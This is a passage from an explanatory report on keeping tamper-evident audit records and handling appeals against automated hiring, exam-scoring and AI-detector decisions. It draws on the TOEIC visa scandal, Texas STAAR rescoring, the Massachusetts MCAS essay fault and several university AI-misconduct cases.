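These techniques are older than current AI. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for computers that an attacker might take over. The computer changes its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder cannot alter earlier entries without detection. As Solozobov notes, their design cannot stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones after the break-in. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach used a tree to shorten proofs. For a log of 80 million events,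 they estimated that a proof might take up 800 MB with a chain, compared with 3 KB with their tree. Certificate Transparency, started by Google engineers, applies the same idea to the certificates that identify websites. Its logs are public, and anyone can check that a newer version still contains everything in an older one.

### Records lost before the software saves them

To save time, software often announces a decision before writing the log. If the computer crashes in between, the employer has no record of a rejection the applicant has already received. Beshane argues that no hash or signature can repair this, because there is no record to hash or sign. An earlier version of his own system wrote its log in the background, and the released software did not reproduce the speeds he had reported for it.

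In one test with four processes running on one computer, handing the record to the operating system and replying at once took a median of 0.14 milliseconds, and the system handled about 27,000 requests per second. Waiting until the disk confirmed the write took 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 240 per second. That slowdown would be a serious problem for a payment network, but at 240 per second an employer with 200,000 applications a year would need about 14 minutes of computing for all of them. Schools and employers have no good reason to send a result before the disk confirms that the record is saved.

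Beshane's receipts show whether the record had reached the disk. If a write fails, the system stops instead of skipping a number, and on restart it rejects any log with a gap in the numbering. The test covered one machine and one simple rule. A deployer also needs a second copy in another place, because a disk can fail after confirming a write.

### What a sealed log cannot show

Hashing cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The shift manager's "2 years" of experience would pass every check in this section. Beshane states that a signature shows only that the holder of a key signed a statement, not that a model ran or that its answer was right. His system takes the model's name, the user and the time from whatever software called it.

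A log cannot show on its own that every event was recorded. Numbering the entries exposes a gap only if the missing event once had a number, and a recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot on her phone creates no numbered entry. The deployer can catch some of these cases by comparing the log with an independent count. If the application form received 1,000 CVs and the log holds 997 decision records, three are missing.

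### Visas and voice recognition

Both of these limits were central to a dispute over English tests in the UK. From 2011, many foreign students needed to pass an approved test to get or extend a visa. One was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which the American non-profit ETS ran through outside test centres. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage of stand-ins taking the speaking test for candidates and an invigilator reading out the answers to the multiple-choice paper. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, asked ETS to investigate. The fullest account of what followed is *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending.

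ETS ran voice recognition software over the recordings from 66,471 tests, looking for the same voice under different names. It had not used the technology on TOEIC before, and it ran no pilot and set up no control group. The software flagged 58,464 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners checked each flagged test separately. They confirmed 58% of the flags and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS then looked at the pattern in each test centre and reclassified some results. The Home Office could not say how many, but ETS's lists contain 462 more invalid tests than the listeners had confirmed. For the tests taken in the UK, the outcome was:

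| ETS's classification | Tests | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | Cancelled visas and refused pending applications, with no retake |
| Questionable | 22,476 | Required a new test and an interview from anyone extending a visa |
| Cleared | 2,222 | Nothing |

By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left the country, 2,468 of them by force, though some may have left for other reasons. People with flagged results had won 3,714 appeals at the first level and lost 5,563. Winning did not always clear a person's name, because most could appeal only on human rights grounds such as family life. The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing only up to September 2016, covering 385 cases. In 17% of these, the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the cheating remained unproven.

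The auditors had no doubt that cheating was widespread. Most people with invalid results had scores typical of fluent speakers, and the criminal courts had convicted 25 people involved in organising the frauds. But the auditors found no evidence that the Home Office had looked for innocent people among the accused. About 100 candidates with invalid results had speaking scores below the level required for study, which would be unexpected if a paid expert had sat the test for them. The Home Office replied that some visas required only low scores. A parliamentary committee wrote in *English language tests for overseas students* that it was "staggered" by the Home Office's lack of regard for innocent people.

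### How often the voice check was wrong

For two years the Home Office cancelled visas without any expert opinion on the software. In June 2014 it had sent five civil servants, none of them specialists, to ETS to hear some recordings. In 2015 an expert for the National Union of Students suggested that the software could err in up to 20% of cases and listeners in up to 30%. In 2016 the Home Office's own expert estimated the share of people wrongly identified at well under 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in an ETS pilot on a different test and reasoned that strict human checks would have reduced it. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and neither heard many recordings.

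If 1% of the invalid UK results were wrong, about 340 tests were affected. At 3%, which another expert later thought possible, the number is about 1,000. A log of the software version, the match scores and each listener's verdict would have let the experts estimate the rate from evidence. In *Mohd Nawaz, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2017), the tribunal held that the lack of visible notes by the listeners was not a ground for challenge if the accused person could have a copy of the recording. That is reasonable if the question is whose voice is on the recording.

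### Whether the recording belonged to the candidate

Some students obtained their recordings and heard a stranger's voice. Either a stand-in had taken the test or someone had attached the wrong file to the student's name. To find out which, an investigator needs the *chain of custody*, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it.

That history was incomplete. ETS had converted the audio through several formats for the voice software, and the files that reached the experts no longer carried the original time, date and place. ETS at first released no recordings, then supplied short clips but refused requests for other formats. It refused to give one student any data on his results, saying it destroyed such data after two years. The Home Office told another student that he had taken his test in Leicester, although his bank records put him in London that day.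 He was told that this did not help him, because a stand-in could still have sat the test. The National Audit Office also found that ETS's lists wrongly described about 6,000 people as UK nationals, which the Home Office could not explain.

### How the courts treated the gaps

In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, held that the Home Office had enough evidence to require an answer from the two accused men. It then found for the men because the general evidence had "multiple frailties" and they had given their own evidence. According to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022), a cross-party group of MPs and peers concluded in 2019 that the evidence was "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe".

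The Upper Tribunal had fuller evidence in *DK and RK* (2022) and reached a much firmer view than it had before. It called the evidence "amply sufficient" to prove cheating on the balance of probabilities unless the candidate had a credible answer. It accepted that the converted recordings had lost their metadata, but the experts had shown only that an error was possible, and nobody had found one. Each candidate's login generated a unique number that identified the person, the session and the part of the test. The tribunal reasoned that centres selling fraudulent passes would take care to credit the right customers, and that ETS, which ran 50 million tests a year, could hardly have kept its business if it mixed up candidates' answers.

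The two appellants had obtained their recordings, and neither claimed to be the speaker. Both gave poor accounts of the day. One remembered ten to twelve people in a session of 27. The Home Office said 20 of the 27 had used stand-ins. The tribunal dismissed both appeals.

Its reasoning is strong against the theory of a general muddle, but it gives much less help to a candidate whose centre hid the fraud. The Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Varkey & Anor* (2024) describes centres with hidden rooms. In one method, honest candidates sat the test in the open room while stand-ins took the same test next door, and the centre uploaded only the stand-ins' versions, so a genuine candidate could have been unaware of the fraud. The tribunal accepted that a centre could have done this but held that the possibility did not make it probable. It upheld the audit trail linking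 recordings to candidates and ruled against Mr Varkey.

A hash of each recording, stored outside ETS on the day of the test, would have shown whether anyone swapped or relabelled files after the upload. It would not have detected the hidden-room fraud, because the centre itself uploaded the false recording. To detect that, ETS needed evidence from the test room that the centre did not control, such as ETS's own video or a photograph taken during the speaking test. In the criminal trials, some of the best evidence about individual tests came from the fraudsters' private files. One centre kept a spreadsheet of 795 tests, 145 of which had a second name in brackets, apparently the stand-in's.

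The Home Office's instructions to caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), rely on the 2022 and 2024 rulings. If a tribunal clears someone of cheating, they normally get six months' permission to stay so they can make a new application. If they are abroad, they normally get a free visa application instead. In February 2024, The PIE News' *TOEIC scandal* (2024) reported that 23 students who had won their appeals were seeking compensation as a group, and that the Home Office thought it "too soon" for a streamlined scheme.

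### Choosing how long to keep the record

Mr Varkey's disputed test was in June 2012. The Home Office first accused him of using a stand-in in 2017, and the tribunal ruled in 2024. A testing company that deleted everything after two years would have had no records left to show either side when he was accused.

A deployer should start from the challenges it could face and work back to a date. For each place where it recruits or examines people, it needs the longest period in which someone can bring a claim, the event that starts the clock, any period for which the law orders it to keep records, and some extra time for a claim to reach it. The later of the two resulting dates is the deletion date. Take an employer that rejects four applicants on 20 March 2027 and allows two months for a claim to arrive:

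| Where the applicant applied | Period that decides the date | Delete on |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Two months to raise a claim, then three to sue | 20 October 2027 |
| Colorado | Three-year duty to keep records | 20 March 2030 |
| California | Four-year duty to keep records | 20 March 2031 |
| France | Five years to sue for discrimination | 20 May 2032 |

The GDPR allows an organisation to keep identifiable data only as long as it needs them for its purpose, so an employer cannot keep everything until 2032 just because that is simpler. A French time limit does not justify holding a German applicant's CV for five years. Even for French applicants, choosing 2032 is a judgement, because the five years run from when the discrimination comes to light, which can be much later than the rejection. An employer cannot keep every file indefinitely in case of a late claim, and should record why it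 accepted the remaining risk.

System records need a different rule, because staff who delete them by age may destroy the evidence for decisions that people can still challenge. An employer that used deployment DEP-31 from February 2027 to June 2029 has to keep the deployment's versions, settings and approvals until the last decision record that refers to them has been deleted. If that record is for a French vacancy filled in June 2029, the employer has to keep them until August 2034.

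Exam boards and universities cannot set retention periods by claimants' time limits alone, because they can reopen results themselves. If a board reserves the power to withdraw a certificate after ten years but deletes the script and the flagged clip after one year, the candidate cannot defend herself. It would be fairer for the board to rule out acting on a software flag once it has deleted the material behind it than to keep the evidence for ten years, which is hard to justify for thousands of people whom nobody suspects.

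### Stopping deletion when a dispute begins

A *legal hold* is an instruction to suspend the normal deletion of records that a dispute may need. A formal claim, a lawyer's letter, a regulator's enquiry or an appeal that alleges discrimination should trigger one. The person who receives the complaint seldom runs the deletion software, so the hold has to be a setting in that software that overrides the deletion date, not just an email asking colleagues to be careful.

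Suppose the German applicant's lawyer writes on 4 August 2027, eleven weeks before the employer would delete her file. The employer should do the following that day:

- Mark her decision record and those of everyone else in the pool, because her rank depended on theirs.
- Mark the system record for the deployment identifier on her file.
- Tell the vendor to suspend its own deletion, and get a written confirmation.
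- Log who placed the hold, when, and which records it covers.

If the case ends in May 2029 and nobody appeals, the employer lifts the hold. The software then deletes the files because their normal deletion date has passed. Someone should review open holds every few months, since an employer that forgets to lift them ends up keeping everything.

The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data for a legal claim. Under Article 18, if an employer no longer needs an applicant's data but she needs them for a claim, she can require the employer to keep them and use them for almost nothing else. She should ask when she first suspects a mistake, because the employer cannot keep data it has already deleted.

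### Keeping evidence without keeping everyone's file open

Most applicants never complain, but the employer has to keep their records in case they do. The employer can reduce the intrusion by moving the records out of daily use and ending recruiters' access once the vacancy closes. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, uses the term "intermediate archiving" for the stage when an organisation no longer needs a file for its daily work but has a legal reason to keep it. Only a few people may open the file during this stage.

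Deletion then seems to conflict with the hash chain. Solozobov notes a similar conflict for records on a blockchain, between a log that nobody can alter and a right to have data erased. If an employer removes entry 2 from a chain, the check on entry 3 fails.

Keeping personal data out of the hash chain lets an employer delete an applicant's data without breaking the chain. The software encrypts each applicant's file with a separate key and puts only the decision number and the hash of the encrypted file into the chain. On the deletion date, the employer destroys the key, which makes every copy of the file unreadable, including old backups and those on the vendor's servers. The chain remains valid because the hash has not changed. The employer should also delete the encrypted file where it can, since an encryption method that is secure now may not be in twenty years.

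Anyone who can delete an encryption key can destroy evidence in a second by making the file unreadable, and every hash will still match. The employer should therefore require two people to delete a key, extend legal holds to keys, and record each deletion in the hash chain, along with the date it was due. If someone deletes a key five months early, an inspector can then see that and ask why.

### Who may read the log

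Ojewale and colleagues want an audit trail to have defined permissions for legitimate access, so that it can serve both internal review and outside oversight. For a hiring tool, the permissions might look like this:

| Reader | What they can open |
|---|---|
| The person affected | Her own decision record, without other people's data |
| First reviewer | Her own cases until the vacancy closes; she can add entries but not change them |
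| Appeal reviewer | The whole decision record under appeal and the system record linked to it |
| Analyst comparing selection rates | Scores, versions and outcomes, without names or CVs |
| Vendor's support staff | Technical logs, and one applicant's file if the deployer approves it |
| Database administrator | Encrypted files, but not the keys |

The software should log each time someone opens a file. If a manager read an applicant's record an hour before the appeal reviewer received it, the reviewer ought to know. The affected person should receive the original files with their timestamps and other metadata, because the accused students could do little with a short clip in a converted format.

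Vendors will object that some of this material is a trade secret. That claim is plausible for the model's weights but weak for what the tool extracted from one person's CV. It helps if the contract lists what the vendor cannot treat as confidential, including each applicant's input, extracted facts, score and threshold, along with the version label and the dates of changes. For the rest, the contract can let an independent expert rerun decisions under a duty of confidentiality. Houston's teachers needed something similar, but their school district had no right to provide it.

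### Securing the vendor's part after the contract ends

The Home Office's dealings with ETS show that a contract may get little attention when the tool costs the buyer nothing. The Home Office first appointed ETS in 2007–08 without any contract. In 2010–11 it ran a competition with little commercial advice, and it expected providers to use subcontractors but identified no risks from this. It skipped the usual approvals because candidates paid for the tests and the ministry had no direct costs. When the dispute began, the records that mattered belonged to ETS, over which the Home Office had very little control.

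Standard data protection terms can cause audit records to be lost. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a vendor that handles data on a deployer's behalf must delete or return all of it when the service ends, as the deployer chooses. Many contracts make deletion automatic a few weeks later. If an employer changes vendors in June, the records needed to explain its May decisions may be gone by September.

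The contract should therefore contain terms that outlast it:

- **Regular export.** The vendor sends the deployer each decision's extracted input, raw output and version label every day, in a documented format. The deployer does not have to ask for them in the middle of a dispute.
- **Return before deletion.** The vendor deletes nothing at the end until the deployer confirms in writing that it has received and opened the export.
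- **System record.** The vendor keeps release notes, test results and old versions until the deployer's last dependent decision record expires, or hands them over.
- **Holds.** The vendor suspends deletion within two working days of a notice, and makes its subcontractors do the same.
- **Reruns.** For an agreed period and price, the vendor will run an old input through the old version. If it cannot keep the version running, it says so before the deployer signs.
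- **Failure or sale.** An independent agent holds a copy of the system record and releases it to the deployer if the vendor closes or a buyer discontinues the tool.
- **A witness.** The vendor names someone who will explain in a statement how it stored and labelled the records. In *DK and RK* no evidence came directly from ETS, and the tribunal relied partly on the company's reputation.

A school that buys a marking tool online with a credit card cannot negotiate these terms as a large employer can, but it can still download its records every month and save the vendor's release notes. If the tool allows neither, the school should not use it for decisions that a student might challenge. The section on lawsuits covers who legally controls applicants' data on a vendor's servers, but the answer matters much less to a deployer that already holds its own copy. The deployer should test that copy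 before the contract ends by asking someone who never worked with the tool to reconstruct an old decision from the exported files.

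## Handling one person's appeal

The employer that rejected the shift manager applicant in March 2027 already has proof of its mistake, because the decision record contains both her CV and the "2 years" of experience that its software extracted from it. But nobody will compare the two unless she objects, and the letter she received ("Other candidates matched the role more closely") gave no specific reason she could dispute.

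### A letter she can answer

A useful rejection letter contains facts that the applicant can recognise as right or wrong. Thornhill's comment on the Colorado rules, published by Contestability, describes an applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience for a job that requires twelve. The applicant can argue that the four-month figure is wrong, that the employer misapplied the requirement, or that it drew the wrong conclusion.

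The shift manager applicant's letter could have read:

> We have not shortlisted you for shift manager (decision D-58213). Software scored your application 61, and the threshold was 65. It counted 2 years of relevant experience, and the job asks for 5. If any of this is wrong, reply to this email by 23 March. You do not need a form or any documents.

Suppose she asks for reasons and the employer sends her this version on 15 March. She replies the next day that she has been a shift supervisor since March 2022. The employer should treat any reply that disputes the result as an appeal, whether or not it uses the word. It gives the appeal a number, confirms receipt and suspends the scheduled deletion of her file. It also assigns an appeal reviewer who had no part in the first decision and can overturn it without asking anyone's permission.

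### Comparing the record with the CV

The reviewer looks up D-58213. When an applicant gives no number, staff can search by name and vacancy, and should check the times in case the person applied twice. The reviewer then compares the CV with the facts the software extracted from it. For an essay, she would compare the scan with the recognised text. Here the record lists two years of experience, but the CV lists seven.

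Next she opens the system record for DEP-31. She confirms that extraction software 2.8 and scoring tool 5.3 were live at 09:14 on 8 March, and that the employer applied the threshold of 65 to every applicant. If a manager had raised the threshold halfway through, that would be a separate reason to reconsider the rejection.

She then asks the vendor for a replay, and the vendor sends back four results:

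| Input | Software | Years counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts as recorded | Scoring 5.3 | 2 | 61 |
| Original PDF | Extraction 2.8, scoring 5.3 | 2 | 61 |
| Corrected facts | Scoring 5.3 | 7 | 85 |
| Corrected facts | Scoring 5.4 | 7 | 78 |

The recorded facts produce the recorded score, so the record matches what the tool did. The software misreads the PDF the same way when run again, so it has probably misread the dates of other people who write them like this. With the right facts, version 5.3 gives a score of 85.

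The vendor's support staff produced the score of 78 by mistake, using a newer release that gives at most 33 points for experience instead of 40. She passes under either version. Someone with a smaller margin might pass under one and fail under the other, so the reviewer should use the version used for the original decision.

If the tool is a language model, she needs to run each input many times, because its scores vary from run to run. If the old version no longer exists, she should say so in her decision and rely on the comparison with the CV. Brandes counts a record as sufficient on this point if it includes a statement that nobody can repeat the decision and the reason why.

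### A second reading and a decision

The tool would have passed her with the 85, but that score does not show that she suits the job. A manager who has not seen the scores or the rejection should therefore read her CV against the job's requirements. The manager's copy must not show the score, because the Greek teachers stayed close to whatever mark they saw first. Including five or six other CVs from the same vacancy helps hide which applicant has appealed. A school with only one suitable reader can ask that person to write down a judgement before opening the record.

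In this case the manager would have interviewed her, so the employer withdraws the rejection on 25 March. It explains to her by letter that the software counted two years because it did not recognise "to date" as an end date, that her CV shows seven years, and that her corrected score is 85.

The manager might instead have noticed that she lacked a licence the job requires. The employer could still reject her, but it should call this a new decision on a new ground and let her appeal against that too. Brandes describes a US Supreme Court rule that a government agency may later expand on the reason it gave for a decision but may not supply a different one. The rule doesn't bind private employers, but without a similar rule, an employer can search the file for a new reason whenever the first one fails.

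An applicant who loses an appeal needs a fuller letter than one who wins, because she has to decide whether to take the matter further. The letter should set out each point she raised and what the reviewer checked and found.

### Correcting what depended on the score

An old score can affect decisions long after an appeal. The shift manager applicant's score of 61 may be in a ranking that the hiring manager downloaded, in the employer's pool of past candidates, or in data the vendor uses to adjust its tool. Someone has to trace each copy and tell whoever holds it about the correction. The original entries in the audit trail stay unchanged, and new entries record the correction.

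School ratings in Texas show how long this can take. The state rates schools from A to F, based largely on its standardised STAAR tests. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the published 2025 ratings left out 4,370 rescoring requests from the Arlington school district, which said it had sent them on time. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, 38 Arlington schools received higher scores that December, and some moved up a whole letter grade. Until then, parents comparing schools saw ratings based on the old scores.

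The appeal needs a log entry of its own, linked to the original decision:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Appeal; decision | A-117; D-58213 |
| Request | 16 March 2027: "I have been a shift supervisor since March 2022" |
| Reviewer | Staff code; authority to overturn; no part in the first decision |
| Finding | 2 years recorded, 7 in the file; extraction 2.8 does not recognise "to date" |
| Replays | 61, 61 and 85 on the original version; 78 on 5.4 |
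| Second reading | Would interview; read seven CVs without scores |
| Decision | Rejection withdrawn 25 March 2027; text of the letter |
| Corrections sent to | Hiring manager; candidate pool; vendor |
| Wider check | Opened 25 March 2027; name of the person responsible |

Failed appeals need the same log entry as successful ones. An employer that logs only the successful ones cannot tell whether its reviewers uphold half of all appeals or one in fifty.

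### Other people with the same error

When a mistake comes from something used for many applicants, such as the extraction software, a prompt or a threshold, the employer should look for everyone else it affected. A recruiter who misreads one CV may read the next one correctly, but software that misreads "to date" will do so in every CV where the words appear in the same kind of place.

Suppose the employer has scored 2,400 applications with extraction software 2.8. It searches the extracted facts for any job with a start date and zero months, which also finds people who wrote "ongoing" or "until now". It also searches the original files for "to date", in case the software sometimes misread those words in another way. Together the searches find 80 files. After the employer corrects the errors and rescores the files on version 5.3, 30 people it had rejected score above the threshold.

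If each of those 30 had a 3% chance of appealing, the employer could expect about one appeal (30 × 0.03 = 0.9), and there would be about a 40% chance that none of them appealed (0.97³⁰). An employer that corrects the decision only for the person who appealed would leave the other 29 rejected.

The search has to cover every file. Honawar (2006) reported in *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors; Vows Policy Changes* that in March 2006 the College Board, which runs the American university entrance test, admitted that 4,000 students had received wrong scores the previous October. Less than two weeks later it found 375 more. Its scoring company had failed to recheck 27,000 of the 495,000 tests. Comparing the number of tests rechecked with the number originally scored would have revealed the omission.

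A wider check can also start without an appeal. The Texas Tribune reported that in 2026 Texas officials reviewed short typed answers on the state's reading tests and gave about 27,200 students extra credit for answers such as "ferst" instead of "first". Five districts and nine schools received higher ratings without appealing. The state's essay-scoring software had not marked these answers, so the errors were in ordinary marking rules. The review raised results for about twice as many students as all the individual rescoring requests for that spring's reading tests did.

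### Re-marking in England and Texas

England publishes the most complete figures on exam appeals. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) covers that summer's main school exams, which pupils mostly take at 16 and 18. Schools challenged 4.6% of 6.5 million grades. Exam boards changed about 24% of the challenged grades, or 1.1% of all grades, and almost all of the changes were upwards.

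Schools choose the cases most likely to succeed, so the 24% is not an estimate of the share of all grades that are wrong. At GCSE, they most often challenged a 3, one grade below the 4 that students often need for further study or a job.

Schools can ask exam boards to check for administrative errors only or to review the marking in full. Boards changed 80 of the 1,145 GCSE grades (7%) that went through the administrative check and 25% of those that went through an ordinary review of marking. Human examiners mark these exams, so most corrections come from a second judgement of the answers. When software extracts facts from a CV, a larger share of the errors may be clerical errors that can be found by comparing its output with the original file.

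In Texas, an automated scoring engine has graded most written answers on the STAAR tests since December 2023, and humans have checked about a quarter. Schools requested 2,758 rescores of reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). Human graders raised more than 13,300 of the scores submitted in 2026, about 21%. Scores changed on less than 0.5% of all the open-ended answers on the reading tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s reprint of the article, *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026).

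The corrections that critics of the engine cite don't show that it marks worse than people do. The engine scores roughly three-quarters of answers but gave the original score in only 58% of the cases where the score went up. Human graders gave the other 42%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the engine passes answers to humans when its confidence is low, so humans get harder ones.

A Texas court rejected a similar argument in July 2025, in a lawsuit that school districts had brought against the state. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) quotes Chief Justice Scott Brister's reasoning that a rescore shows whether the software and a human agreed, but not which of them was right. Texas's rules strengthen his point because a rescore can never lower a score, so even random differences between two competent markers can only raise scores.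 In England, where reviewers can lower a mark, 30% of the GCSE component marks that changed on review went down.

Brister's argument is weaker for third-graders. Dallas submitted about 450 of their tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Two reasonable markers might differ by a point or two, but they are unlikely to differ by four this often. Across the state, scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. The state education agency attributed the discrepancies to variability in how writing is marked. A pattern this strong in one age group justifies examining that group's other tests, including those nobody appealed.

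### The Massachusetts essays

In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state test, MCAS, did not fit their essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that when the district reread three of the essays, it found one score off by one point and another off by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and the assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, gave it six.

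The teacher could make the comparison because Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and found a technical fault that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts. It had those essays rescored, and the score distributions of randomly chosen batches were checked again. The state said it had resolved the problem by early August, before families usually receive full reports. It also said the fault affected one or two students per district on average, but its own totals give an average of nearly ten essays per district.

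Massachusetts already had a routine human check. According to DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, software gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained scorers also read 10% of those essays. If the faulty essays were spread evenly, the 10% sample would have included about 140 of them. But they would have made up only 0.2% of the roughly 75,000 essays in the sample, and would hardly have affected a measure of average agreement. The teacher, by contrast, had only a few essays to read and knew her pupils' work.

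### When the only evidence is a detector score

Universities that suspect a student of using AI often rely on detectors, programs that estimate how much of a text a language model wrote. Most of the appeal procedure does not help in these cases. The input is the essay itself, which the detector has usually processed correctly, so there is no input error to find. A replay may return the same percentage or a different one, but neither shows who wrote the essay. The useful evidence, such as notes, drafts and earlier versions of the file, is usually on the student's computer.

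RNZ (2025) reported on a paramedic student at the Australian Catholic University whose case depended on a single report from an AI detector, which attributed 84% of the essay to AI. That figure is the share of the text the software flagged, not the probability that the student cheated. The student submitted dozens of pages of evidence in reply. The university told another student that a ten-week wait was within the time allowed.

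A New York court dealt with this problem in January 2026. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, received a zero for an essay after the detector Turnitin scored it 100%. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both scored it 0%. An appeal reviewer who has only these three numbers cannot tell which is right. The university found against him and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

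Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to remove it from his record. The judge held that the professor had undermined his own accusation by later emailing Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. The office had also failed to consider the other two detector results or to let Newby bring an adviser. The officer who issued the finding had handled the appeal himself, which she wrote made the word "appeal" meaningless. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found he had not used AI, but she held only that the university had no valid basis for its finding.

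The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, published four such cases in July 2025. In the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a student with autism protested that the same detector had wrongly flagged an earlier essay. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work but did not show the student all of it. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then cleared the student. In another case, the OIA found that a university had shown an international student none of its evidence before questioning them about the essay, and had dismissed the appeal because "the grounds had not been met".

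The transcript of an oral examination decided part of the third case. A panel claimed that the student had admitted in the examination to using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the full transcript and found that the student had only described using Google to look up synonyms. The university had also not asked for notes and drafts, although its own procedures required it to. The OIA still accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

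The OIA reports that the fourth student lost because they had told examiners that they used AI and had not declared it. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis that also contained fabricated references. Both sides can examine an admission or an invented source, and a university that looks for such evidence does not need to rely on a percentage.

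Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, wants universities to stop using AI detectors as primary evidence until someone has independently validated them. She cites a Stanford study in which seven detectors wrongly classified more than 61% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. The University of Waterloo dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and Curtin University followed in January 2026. Detectors may have improved since the Stanford test, but the person accused still could not check the result of a more accurate one.

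Under the OIA's *Casework note*, the university bears the burden of proof and should share detector reports, consider other evidence and keep records that make an appeal possible. In practice that means saving the flagged passages, the detector's version, whatever else raised suspicion, any drafts the student supplied and a transcript of every interview. If the file contains only a score, the appeal reviewer should withdraw the accusation. Some students who cheated will go unpunished, and the OIA acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data how much AI use universities miss. But a university that wants to catch them can ask for drafts or hold a short oral examination soon after submission.

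### Who appeals, and who doesn't

Critics say that appeals make the injured person do the work, that few people use them, and that those who do tend to have money or confidence. The education figures support much of this. In Texas, requests rose 23-fold in two years under the same scoring system. The director of a school accountability centre there told Menchaca that more districts had learned they could ask. The low number of appeals in spring 2024 therefore mainly reflected how few people knew about them.

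Cost can also discourage appeals. Texas charges $50 for a rescore that does not raise the score, and it bills the district for requests the district submits, according to the state's instructions in *Reporting Events*. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most pupils come from low-income families, told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to risk the money. The district paid instead and submitted 59 of the school's tests. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven students moved from failing to passing in English. Some of them avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in a period set aside for basketball.

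Going to court is even harder. Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion. According to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a student suing the University of Michigan could not do so anonymously, so clearing her name in court would make the accusation public.

The OIA, the student ombudsman, received 4,234 complaints in 2025. About 20% of the complaints it closed ended in a settlement or a full or partial win for the student. Law students were the most over-represented, perhaps because they are more confident with formal procedures. But 42% of complainants disclosed a disability, and international students were also over-represented, so the people who use this free service are not simply the most advantaged.

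Organisations can make it easier to appeal. A bill in the Texas Legislature proposed free human rescoring for any failing student whose parent asked for it. Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* has since announced that humans would automatically rescore long essays when a student was one point below the next level, starting with the December 2025 high school tests. Nobody has to apply or pay, but the rule could miss an essay like the Lowell pupil's, because losing six points can leave a student more than one point below the next level.

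As critics argue, an organisation should not depend on appeals to find its mistakes. Texas's own review of short answers helped more students than appeals did, and those students did not have to know that anything was wrong. Appeals still catch errors that routine checks miss, because the person affected knows things that nobody else does, such as what her CV was meant to say. An organisation gets most of the benefit of appeals by making them free and easy, then checking for the same errors in the files of people who did not appeal.

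### After someone else has the job

The shift manager applicant won her appeal on 25 March, but another candidate had accepted the job on 19 March. An exam board can raise one pupil's mark without taking anything from another, but an employer that has filled its only vacancy would have to take the job from someone who did nothing wrong to give it to her.

The remedy depends on how far she would probably have got. The corrected score and the second reading show that she should have had an interview, not that she would have been hired. If the employer had interviewed her alongside five equally strong candidates, she would have had about a one-in-six chance of the job. The employer can invite her straight to interview for the next shift manager vacancy, remove any "previously rejected" marker from her file, and confirm in writing that it made a mistake. Compensation is harder to obtain, because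 an honest sifting error usually gives an applicant no claim unless it amounts to discrimination or breaks data protection law.

It would be better to settle appeals before making an offer. Thornhill asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and in hiring that means keeping a place open. Legal deadlines won't ensure that a review finishes before the offer. In Colorado an employer has up to 30 days to send the letter and, under the adopted rules, 45 days to finish a review, so the process can take 75 days even if the applicant replies at once.

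An employer can handle the most important part of the appeal much faster, because comparing a CV with the extracted facts takes about a minute. It could send rejection letters right after sifting the applications, allow five working days for replies, and compare the disputed files before interviews begin. Other candidates would wait about a week longer. If the employer needs someone urgently, it can keep one interview slot free instead. If the letter of 9 March had mentioned the two years of experience, the applicant could have replied the next day, nine days before the other candidate accepted.

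## Inspecting many decisions at once

After the shift manager appealed, the employer searched for other people the same mistake had shut out and found 29. Some faults never lead to an appeal, because each decision looks ordinary on its own. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tutoring company settled an EEOC claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A 57-year-old woman would have learned only that she had not got the job, but anyone who sorted all the applicants by sex and age would have seen the cut-off.

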